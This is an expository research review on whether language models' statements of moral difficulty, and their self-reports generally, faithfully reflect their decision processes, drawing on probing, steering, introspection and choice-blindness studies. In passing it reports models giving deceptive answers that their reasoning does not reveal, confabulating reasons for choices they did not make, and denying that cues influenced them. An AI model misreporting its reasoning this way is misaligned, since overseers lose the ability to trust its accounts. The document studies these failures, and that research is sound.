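Stated difficulty depends partly on which values a model says are at stake, and its advice may not reflect those values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) gave models up to 4,941 everyday and moral problems. For each problem, a model said whether advice to the user should encourage or discourage each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. In separate prompts, the same model wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model then identified the values in the text.

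The match between the models' stated values and their immediate advice scored between 0.44 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels get about 0.30. Written reasoning lowered the score by about 0.04 in GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, because the reasoning looks principled without making the advice more consistent with the stated values.

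Part of the gap is unavoidable. A model can endorse both loyalty and fairness, but if it advises telling the friend's secret, it has to give up some loyalty. This trade-off can't explain why reasoning made the match worse, although the drop is small and the model that labeled the values agreed only moderately with human labels.

*Principled Under Pressure* found that moral reasoning moved choices toward the model's own judgment. One of its models was Llama-3.1-8B, which Rakshit and colleagues also tested, so the two results probably differ because the studies measured different things. *Principled Under Pressure* measured whether a single choice broke or respected a norm, while Rakshit and colleagues scored ten values in free text. A model's choice could move toward its own judgment even while the accompanying text mentions fewer of the values the model endorsed.

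Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. A researcher who counted opposing considerations in the reasoning might therefore find more conflict than the advice reflects. Reading only the advice could make a contested decision look simple.

### Evidence from factual questions

Experiments on factual questions have better controls, since the answers can be right or wrong. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, did not use self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model could answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, and its goal was to maximize the team's score. If the model can use its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions on which its answer probabilities were spread out in an earlier test.

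Ackerman controlled for the question's subject and length and, for some questions, people's difficulty ratings. For models that returned token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, delegation had a correlation of up to nearly 0.5 with the entropy of the earlier answers and at most 0.3 with whether the earlier answer was right. Newer models generally did better, but many relied more on surface cues than on their own uncertainty.

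Researchers could use the model's guess about other people as a control for dilemmas too, by asking it in a separate conversation how evenly people would divide on each one. If the model's difficulty ratings predict its margins no better than this guess does, there is no reason to treat the ratings as reports about itself.

Ackerman's other game, the Second Chance Game, also adapts well to moral dilemmas. Researchers tell a model that its earlier answer was wrong and ask for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would normally answer. Recent models had modest success, changing their answers somewhat more often than when a neutral message said only that the response had been lost. For dilemmas, researchers could ask a model in a fresh conversation to pick the option it would normally reject. This requires no correct answer, and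 models should fail most often on close choices.

Other experiments compare stated confidence with decisions directly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or abstain on factual, scientific and mathematical questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model maximizes its expected score by answering only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

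The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 51% under penalties of 10 or more, yet only 19% of its decisions followed the rule. Telling models to base the decision on their confidence made no noticeable difference. Stated confidence stayed the same as penalties rose, which Wang and colleagues present as another failure to consider the penalty. That criticism seems unfair, because a higher penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right.

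They also argue that the confidence figures contain useful information that the models don't act on, because applying the rule to those figures greatly reduced the losses. But on the hardest questions, every model still scored below zero with the rule, while abstaining every time would have scored zero. So the improvement came largely from answering less often and is weak evidence that the figures were informative.

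Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts which answers a model will later withhold, and the same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. Confidence can put a model's answers in roughly the right order even if the model sets its cutoff for withholding them badly. Similarly, a model that almost never responds to a dilemma by flipping a coin or deferring to the user might still rate its closest choices as the hardest. A rank correlation between stated difficulty and the closeness of the choice is therefore a fairer test than the rate of deferring.

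The correlation between what models say and what they do can still be weak. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested whether models abandon what they know when the prompt contains a conflicting claim. In six of eight model configurations, models that followed the claim tended to state lower confidence, but the correlations were only −0.16 to −0.23, so stated confidence accounted for about 3% to 5% of the variation in whether they followed it. The other two configurations, Claude with and without extended thinking, showed no correlation. Claude's confidence ratings varied more than any other model's, so a lack of variation can't be the reason.

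### Calling a choice hard and choosing firmly

Models often express indecision when asked for a preference but choose decisively when they have to. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models answered "Equal" or "Depends" to between 48% and 100% of the questions asking for a preference. According to *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), four large commercial models, all extensively trained on human preferences, consistently recommended the same action even where common-sense morality gives no obvious answer.

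This combination is not necessarily a contradiction. A model may call a choice hard because the loss is serious, as in the army medic's case. Or it may treat one reason as overriding all the others. Flanigan and Si mention theories in which people treat some duties as absolute prohibitions instead of weighing them. A model that never breaks a solemn promise would keep the friend's secret every time, however much the third person stands to lose. It could accurately say that the reasons for telling are strong and still have a large margin.

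Another explanation is that the model calls the choice hard because people do. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by changing the facts and the wording separately. If they raise the third person's loss from a few coins to their life savings, a model with a veto should rate the stakes higher while its margin stays about the same. If anguished wording alone raises the ratings just as much, the model is responding to style.

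Forced choices can also make a model look firmer than it is. *Mind the Gap* leaves out "Equal" and "Depends" answers when it compares stated preferences with choices, because ties would prevent it from ranking values. That is reasonable for ranking, but a study of difficulty would have to keep those answers, since some of them may mark close cases.

### Sounding sure and wavering

A model can also sound sure about a choice that it makes differently from one conversation to the next. This is harder for a user to notice, because each conversation contains only one answer. Suppose a model recommends keeping the secret in 50 conversations and telling in the other 50. Each explanation only has to support the answer the model has already written, so all 100 could sound confident.

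Reading the model's reasoning may not help, since Yuan and colleagues' rater often failed to predict deceptive answers from it. A confidence rating given after an answer may simply fit that answer. A better test is to ask the model, in a fresh conversation, how often it would choose each option if it faced the dilemma 100 times, and then compare its reply with the actual counts.

Training can make a model sound more certain and less sensitive to the order of the options, while making it more likely to accept the user's framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a model trained on its own ratings of its moral arguments changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases when the options were swapped, down from 14.3%. Its indirect wording fell by 10.6 percentage points, as rated by a separate judge model. But it also accepted the user's framing of a problem 4.3 percentage points more often. Testing only the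 order of the options would have made the firmer tone seem justified.

The training also did little to stop the model from taking sides. When each party in turn described the same conflict, the trained model supported whoever was telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced this to 27% and order flips to 2.1%. They also removed nearly all the indirect wording, so in this case a more direct tone came with more stable verdicts. But tone alone would not have shown which of the two models was more stable. To check whether a confident recommendation is stable, a user can ask again in a new conversation, with the options reversed and the story told from the other person's side.

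## Signs of conflict inside the model

Asking the same question again in a new conversation can show that a model's recommendation is unstable, but not whether strong reasons on both sides caused the instability. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look there for more direct evidence. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. If one pattern in these numbers encoded how much a promise matters and another encoded how much a third person stands to lose, researchers could tell a serious dilemma from a trivial one even if the choice probabilities were the same.

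### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. They collect the activations h for texts with known labels, such as acceptable and wrong acts, and leave the model itself unchanged. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a text lies along it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a common reason for keeping probes this simple: a more complex classifier might work out the concept for itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had already done so.

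Probes can sometimes predict a model's decision before it writes anything. In *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a model received conflicting instructions, and probes used its activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction, if either, it would follow. They scored above 0.89 in every setting, where chance is normally 0.5. However, the score pools three outcomes that were not equally common. If the outcomes split 80/10/10, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave the outcomes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% would score 0.85.

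A probe can read a signal that the model doesn't use. For example, the activations might encode the number of letters in the friend's name, and a probe could read this perfectly, although it has no bearing on whether to keep the secret. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers can steer the model, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. If this changes the model's choice as expected, and adding random directions of the same size doesn't, the model probably uses something along the probe's direction.

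### When two ethical probes disagree

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for conflict between two moral theories. They trained one probe on scenarios about duties (deontology) and another on scenarios about consequences (utilitarianism). They then applied both to the same scenario and combined the resulting probabilities, p_d and p_u, into a conflict score:

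C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Here c is a probe's confidence, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at either extreme.

| p_d | p_u | Situation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Both confident, opposite answers | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Both confident, same answer | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | One undecided | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | Both undecided | 0.01 |

The score resembles the measure of ambivalence that takes the smaller of the positive and negative strengths. The score is high only when both are high, so in principle it could distinguish conflict from indifference.

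Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers for each scenario whose conflict score was in the top or bottom quarter. In Mistral 7B, scenarios with more conflict had more varied answers, with a correlation of 0.362 between conflict and choice entropy (p = 0.004). The correlation was 0.290 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.317 in Llama-3.3-70B. Even the largest correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation in entropy, and leaving out the middle half of the scenarios usually makes a correlation larger.

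Xu and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the scenarios might explain the link. An ambiguous or complicated text could confuse both probes and also split the model's answers, without any conflict between duty and consequences. They recommend controlling for the margin, among other things. That test would be hard to pass, because the entropy of repeated answers largely measures the margin too. A more useful test of whether the score captures conflict would compare scenarios with equal margins and check whether the model's answers flip more often in those with higher scores when an edit changes the emphasis on a reason.

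Their later checks weaken the result further. The probes' readings of a scenario correlated poorly with those of a paraphrase, so the probes depended partly on wording. Steering the model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate. The directions may therefore reflect the task's format more than ethics.

High conflict scores could also come from probes that are wrong but highly confident. Probes trained on one theory's scenarios are often applied to another's, and in Llama-3.3-70B, probes stayed confident on unfamiliar scenarios even when their accuracy was close to chance. Even an accurate probe's confidence doesn't measure the strength of a reason; for example, a probe could assign 99% probability to someone having broken a promise even if the promise was trivial.

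### Conflict or the topic of conflict

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied how models represent moral dilemmas. It used six values, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority, from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. For each of the 15 possible pairs of values, it used 20 short texts in which the two values conflict, each matched with a neutral sentence. One set of probes was trained to distinguish texts about a single value from neutral text, and another to distinguish each type of dilemma from neutral text.

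If the model represented a dilemma only as a combination of its two values, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane containing the two values' directions. In OLMo-2 1B, an average of 12% of the dilemma direction's squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4% for planes formed by two unrelated values and about 0.1% expected for a random direction. The model's representation of a dilemma therefore reflects which values are involved, but most of it lies outside that plane. Results were similar in the larger OLMo-2 7B.

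The paper's conclusion, in its abstract, that the model represents "moral tension itself" is much too strong. The paper also suggests that most of the remainder could come from a difference in style, because the dilemmas read like small stories while the single-value texts are plain statements. The probes only had to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they could use any difference between the two, including style.

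A large remainder is also normal when the texts differ. Reblitz-Richardson estimated directions for the same six values from a second, independent collection of vignettes. The two directions for each value had a cosine similarity of at most 0.21, so they shared at most about 4% of their squared length. These estimates are rough because the second collection had only five texts per value. Still, if two directions for loyalty can differ this much, a dilemma direction that lies mostly outside its two values doesn't need a special explanation.

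The two values also contributed almost equally to the part inside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model keeps both claims in tension before choosing. But any text that features both care and authority should register on both directions, even if the choice is lopsided. In one text, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The text clearly pits care against authority, but many readers would side with the nurse at once, and the nurse has already acted. The study did not ask the models to choose, so it can't show whether they were closer to an even split on some dilemmas than on others.

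A probe for conflict in the model's own choice would need labels based on the model's behavior. Researchers could label dilemmas by how evenly the model's answers split, match those with even and uneven splits for topic and style, and test the probe on new dilemmas. They could also compare two versions of the dilemma about the friend's secret, one in which the third person stands to lose a few coins and one in which they stand to lose their life savings. The two texts would be almost identical, so if the probe's reading changed along with the split in the model's answers, the topic would be unlikely to explain the change.

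### Ratings and the state before the question

Even with a good probe for conflict, researchers would still need to test whether a model's difficulty ratings track the probe's measurements. *Don't Ask* tested this kind of link for four emotional states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Eight models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each had 100 conversations with a simulated user. The researchers built the wellbeing probe, for example, by comparing a model's activations when told to act happy with its activations when told to act sad.

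After each of the model's responses, the researchers opened a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability as the first token of the model's reply. They compared this average with the probe's readings during the original response and at the start of its reply.

The ratings followed the later reading more closely than the earlier one. Among the combinations of model and state with a significant positive link, the earlier reading explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the later one explained 13.6%. The question also moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without the question. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as far. The 13.6% may be too high, because the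 model produces the rating from the same activations that the later probe reads, so the probe could be picking up the rating itself.

Steering along these directions changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the ratings depend on them. But the link was not very specific. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when random matching would produce about 8. A more sensitive comparison found that ratings were slightly more closely associated with their own probes than with the others. Models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of the assistant in the third person.

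If difficulty ratings behave the same way, a rating given after a decision may depend mostly on what the model computes when it reads the rating question. The rating would then be a judgment about the dilemma rather than a report on the earlier decision. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model repeatedly asked for its self-reports to be checked against evidence of its internal states. This is sensible, but researchers should collect that evidence before they ask for the report.

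### Answer thrashing

A mathematics case combines switching between answers, distressed language and internal signs of emotion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing," in which the model's reasoning during training alternated between two answers. In the published example, the model correctly calculates the area of a triangle as 24 cm² but keeps writing 48. Its reasoning includes complaints about writing 48 by accident, text in capital letters and a claim that a demon is responsible. The model then writes that it will answer 48 and gives 48 as its final answer.

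The answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic traced the error to a feature, which is a pattern of activations that researchers find without labeling examples in advance. This feature promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem. The model had apparently memorized 48 and calculated 24. This differs from a moral dilemma because the model's reasoning supported only 24, and only habit favored 48.

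Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts. Thrashing also has causes other than wrong answer keys. The system card reports that it affected such things as variable names in code, and memorized sequences of any kind may be able to trigger it.

Anthropic averaged emotion probe readings over 40 episodes in Mythos Preview. Readings for "stubborn," "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled and returned to normal when it recovered. Readings for "calm" and "content" moved in the opposite direction.

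Anthropic describes thrashing as repeated slips accompanied by awareness and frustration, so the switching and the distress go together partly by definition. This weakens the case for treating thrashing as a report of conflict with internal confirmation. To learn whether distressed language tracks switching, researchers would have to include cases where a model switches answers without complaint, which the description excludes.

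The emotion readings also depend on the words. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations for each emotion to get a direction. Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences between activities, so the model uses them. But the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a fictional character, and they help the model predict what comes next. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the assistant's neural activity. A jump in "outraged" at the first slip is therefore expected if the model is about to write outraged text.

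In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. Either the model often had something like anxiety that it didn't express, or the feature responds to long reasoning more generally. Either way, the feature's activity can't confirm that a particular complaint reflects an internal state.

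The model's description of the switching is accurate, since it did keep writing 48. But the earlier slips were already in its text, so any reader could have noticed the same thing and could probably have predicted the final 48. The text describes the slips as accidents or possession, and there is no mention of a memorized answer in the published excerpt. Most likely, the model continued a record of repeated mistakes the way an exasperated person would.

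Claude Opus 4.6 gave a better explanation in an interview, saying that something external to its reasoning was overriding its computation. However, Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so this explanation may also have come from those drafts.

Researchers could test whether the model can report the pull itself toward 48 by deleting the slips from the text, leaving the pull in place, and checking whether the model still mentions the pull.

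## What a faithful report of deliberation would require

A faithful report is accurate and arises from the process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of an accurate statement that doesn't arise this way, in which a model calls itself a transformer-based language model because it learned to do so in training, not because it inspected its own architecture. If the model still mentioned the pull toward 48 after researchers had deleted the slips, its report would have to depend on something other than its own text.

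### What "I was torn" claims

Researchers can't test a report until they know what quantity it describes. If a model recommends telling the friend's secret and adds, "I was torn," that remark could mean at least four things.

| Reading | What to measure | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The options were close | The margin across many complete runs | A large margin |
| The model needed a lot of evidence | The threshold, calculated from the margin and the tokens before commitment | A threshold no higher than on other dilemmas |
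| The model switched between answers | Changes in the forced answer during this run | The same preferred answer throughout |
| Both sides had strong reasons | The change in log-odds when the prompt omits one side's reasons | Hardly any change for one of the sides |

The last test separates conflict from indifference. Under Flanigan and Si's formula, with β = 4, a serious promise with reasons totaling 0.45 for keeping the secret and 0.40 for telling it gives log-odds of 0.2 for keeping it. Removing the reasons for telling raises the log-odds to 1.8, and removing the reasons for keeping the secret lowers them to −1.6. For a trivial promise, with totals of 0.05 and 0, the log-odds also start at 0.2, but removing either side's reasons changes them by at most 0.2.

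The readings of "torn" can easily disagree. A model might switch between answers three times in every run and still recommend telling in 99 runs out of 100. It would be torn in the sense that it switches, but not in the sense that its options are close. Another model might go straight to an answer in every run, but choose each option half the time.

Only the switching reading of "I was torn" is about a specific run. The margin describes how the model tends to respond to the dilemma, so it is the same whether or not the model switched during that run. Scoring the statement against the margin therefore tests whether the model can describe its tendencies, not whether it can report what just happened. It is better to ask about each reading separately.

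### Five conditions

Here is what a faithful report of closeness should do.

| Condition | Test | How a report fails |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | Compare ratings with margins on many dilemmas | Close and settled choices get the same rating |
| Change with the process | Shift the margin with a relevant fact or further training, then ask again | The margin falls from 5 to 0.2 and the rating stays put |
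| Ignore irrelevant wording | Retell the dilemma in anguished language and measure both again | The rating rises and the margin doesn't change |
| Beat an outside observer | Have another model predict the margin from the same text | The other model does just as well |
| Depend on the decision process | Alter the internal activity behind the choice, leaving the text alone | The margin changes and the rating doesn't |

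The test for irrelevant wording requires measuring the margin again for each version, because wording that shouldn't affect the choice often does. Libert and colleagues found that a paraphrase could shift a choice rate by up to 99 points. If anguished language brings the options closer together, a higher difficulty rating is correct.

A faithful report might not beat an observer if the model's margins closely follow human opinion, so this comparison also needs dilemmas where the model and people disagree.

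*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a similar list of criteria. It scored only the first token of each report so that models couldn't rely on reading their own output. A one-digit difficulty rating, given in a fresh conversation without reasoning, has the same advantage. The study also lists a stricter criterion, that the report come from a representation of the internal state and not from a direct translation of that state into words.

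### Preferences that common sense can't supply

The best evidence for accuracy comes from the original version of the experiment with random preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character that followed these weights.

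In separate conversations, the models reported weights that correlated with the weights they used, as inferred from new choices (0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini). Without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos can't explain the result.

Next, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. Common sense could have helped the models report these preferences, since they probably also used it to make the characters' choices. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people.

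These were mostly consumer choices, not moral dilemmas, and describing one's values is easier than saying which choices are close. In each choice, the lean toward one option is a weighted sum of the differences between the two. If reported and actual weights correlate at ρ, the leans calculated from them also correlate at roughly ρ. But closeness depends only on the size of the lean, and if the leans are roughly normally distributed, their sizes correlate at

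(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ · arcsin ρ − 1) / (π/2 − 1)

This is 0.26 for ρ = 0.54 and 0.52 for ρ = 0.75. A model could therefore describe its weights fairly well, and those descriptions could still be a poor guide to which of its choices were close. Researchers interested in difficulty should ask models about it directly instead of inferring it from stated values.

### Recalling a fact about oneself

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that this design prevents models from guessing their weights or inferring them from their own choices. But they object that training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as a dislike of high ceilings. The model could then recall that fact without using the process that makes a decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility themselves. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*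 describes the general problem, in which an intervention changes an internal state and also produces an accurate report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state.

Singh and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, so this is an argument rather than a finding. But it matters a lot for "I was torn," because a stored fact that conflicts between loyalty and welfare are hard would produce the same remark after a run with six switches or with none.

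To check for this, researchers could generate many runs of one dilemma and compare the model's rating after each run with the number of switches in that run. Because the model could base its ratings on reading its own reasoning, a second model should rate the same text. If the first model's ratings follow the switches more closely than the second's, they probably draw on something beyond the text.

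*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* looked for internal evidence by repeating the random-preference experiment with open models. Qwen3-32B learned to choose accurately well before it could report accurately. Early in training, its choices matched the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports matched the weights in use at only 0.25. Later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to report. A model can therefore choose consistently by preferences that it can't yet describe accurately.

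The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair learned the preferences of one new character and chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

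They confirmed this by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than other reporters to recover the same share of the effect.

This makes it less likely that the reports draw on a stored fact completely separate from whatever drives the choices. The model could still be recalling a stored fact, because the reports and the choices may draw on the same one. If Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings drives both, recalling it is a way of reporting the cause of the choice. That would answer the objection for reports of stable preferences, but not for reports of what happened in a single run.

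Every accurate reporter in the comparison was built on the later stage of training and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage, so the extra training could account for some of the difference between the two groups. Their similarity scores also overlap too much to certify any individual model. An accurate reporter with low similarity might be what the paper calls a correct confabulator, a model whose reports are right but come from an unrelated mechanism.

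### What an outside observer could say

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a high bar for comparing a model's report with an outside observer's. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, the report must be more reliable than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation than the model does.

It is sensible to limit the observer's resources, because anyone who can sample a model's choices can estimate its weights or margins, as researchers do. An observer who samples 60 answers will often know the margin better than the model's one-digit rating could convey. The fair comparison for that rating is a one-digit rating from another model.

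In an earlier study, models read short descriptions of acts, some of them ethical violations, with labels derived from the models' own activations. The models learned to predict the labels of new descriptions, which looked like access to their internal states. Singh and colleagues show that for labels based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, simple classifiers did at least as well using only the words, before any layer had processed them, so the models' success on those labels is weak evidence of such access.

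Another set of labels came from an ethics probe. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels so that the probe no longer tracked ethics, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This failure doesn't show that models lack access, because an arbitrary pattern may be hard to learn from a few examples. But it removes the reason for thinking that the original success required access.

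In their other experiment, the prompt told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected some real injections with few false alarms, but they also reported an injection when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with some concept. Adding a third possible answer, for manipulation through the prompt, didn't enable them to tell the two apart. The models may have been reacting to anything unusual, so a correct report of an injection doesn't show that they recognized the injection itself.

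Difficulty ratings could have the same problem. A bizarre trolley case with an obvious answer might get a high rating just for being bizarre. A good test set would include strange dilemmas that the model answers consistently and ordinary ones where its answers split.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same kind of training. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right only 8.9% of the time, so the ability had to be trained.

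It may have succeeded by working out what it would answer without the hint, which requires no record of an earlier decision. Llama-3.1-8B had no advantage over closely related models on another task, describing what patterns in its own activations represent. It scored 76 out of 100, two related Llama models scored 77, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar the models' activations are. A study of difficulty should therefore include a closely related model, such as the model's previous version, among its observers.

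*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It cites one study in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior. In another study, a model's judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, tracked its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The second study more closely resembles asking a model for a difficulty rating and comparing it with the margin, so it gives reason to be pessimistic about untrained models.

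### Reports that follow a changed process

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether models' reports about their behavior stay accurate when that behavior changes. In the moral judgment task, one of three, a model read posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and judged whether the narrator was to blame. A system prompt framed the story in the first or third person. The model then had to say how its verdict would change without that framing. Because the model reports on changes in its own moral verdicts, this task is much closer to moral conflict than choosing between condos is.

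Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on descriptions of its original behavior. Such training also changes the behavior, so they added a penalty for changing the original answers. Some answers changed anyway, so some of the descriptions no longer fit. In those cases, the trained model's reports about its moral verdicts matched its new behavior 82% of the time, even though it had learned from descriptions of the old behavior. The figure was 79% for multiple-choice questions with hints and 63% for refusals of user requests.

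Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty on drift, the coupling disappeared and the reports fit the old behavior better than the new.

Coupling also extended to behavior the model had learned elsewhere. In one experiment, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. Its reports about them were right 90.5% of the time, which would have been impossible for a model that only remembered its explanation training.

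For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also transplanted activations from one prompt into another. The effects on the answer and on the report correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is expected because the report prompt contains the original question and they made the transplants in that shared text, so the gap between the two models is more informative than the 0.89 alone.

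Each model learned to report on only one kind of cue, and none had to say how hard a choice was. Still, a report such as "I would have blamed you if you had told this in the third person" would help a user more than "I was torn" does, because it is specific and the user can check it in a new conversation.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Fluent reasons are poor evidence that a report reflects how the decision was made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and the researchers sometimes covertly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice the swap and explained why they had picked a face they had in fact rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness.

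Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses, and on some trials the next page presented the rejected response as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Their justifications after missed swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from those for their real choices. But some of those justifications fit the response they had originally chosen, so the original decision had not always been lost.

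Wu then told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called one response unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred this response, it called it focused and clear.

Most models did better. Nine of the 15 accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When the first answer was a label with no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The increase was significant in only four models, and six detected nearly every false claim with or without reasons, so the abstract is misleading when it describes a general surge to over 50%.

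Even if a model detected every false claim about its choice, that would not show it had access to the decision, because it could look up the original choice in the conversation. Acceptance of a false claim is more revealing, because it shows that a model can give reasons for a choice it did not make. This adds to the doubts raised by GPT-5.2's denials that cues had influenced it.

Models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak. Šekrst and Geld cite a similar result in people, who relied more on misleading feedback in their reports when their internal evidence was weak. If the pattern holds for dilemmas, the reasons a model gives are least trustworthy when "I was torn" is most likely to be true.

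The method adapts well to difficulty ratings. In fresh conversations, researchers could tell a model that it had recommended either its usual answer or the one it usually rejects, and then ask how close the choice was. The model's measured margin for the dilemma is the same in both cases, so the ratings should be too. If the model says the choice was easy whichever answer it is told it gave, it is rating the answer rather than the difficulty of the decision.

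### Is accurate prediction enough?

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a self-description as faithful if it is consistent with what the model does across many inputs. On this view, researchers can score a report by how well it predicts the model's behavior. If a model says it would recommend telling with probability q, and it does so in a share p of its runs, the squared error is (q − p)².

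A user mainly needs the model's figure to have a low error. Someone who learns that the model would give the opposite advice in 45 conversations out of 100 should treat the recommendation as little better than a coin flip, however the model arrived at that figure.

The rival view requires a causal connection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes a definition on which a self-report is introspective only if a causal process links the internal state to an accurate description of it. The practical argument for this view is that if a report is accurate for some other reason, it stays accurate only while that reason holds. Suppose a model's ratings match its margins only because both follow human opinion. If the developer retrains the model to be decisive about promises, the margins will grow and the ratings will stay the same. Researchers would have to measure the margins again to discover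 the mismatch, and the ratings would then add little.

Accurate prediction seems enough to support claims about a model's tendencies, as long as the model and the dilemmas resemble those tested. Claims about a particular run require a causal link, which is also the main reason to trust ratings after the model is updated or on unfamiliar dilemmas.

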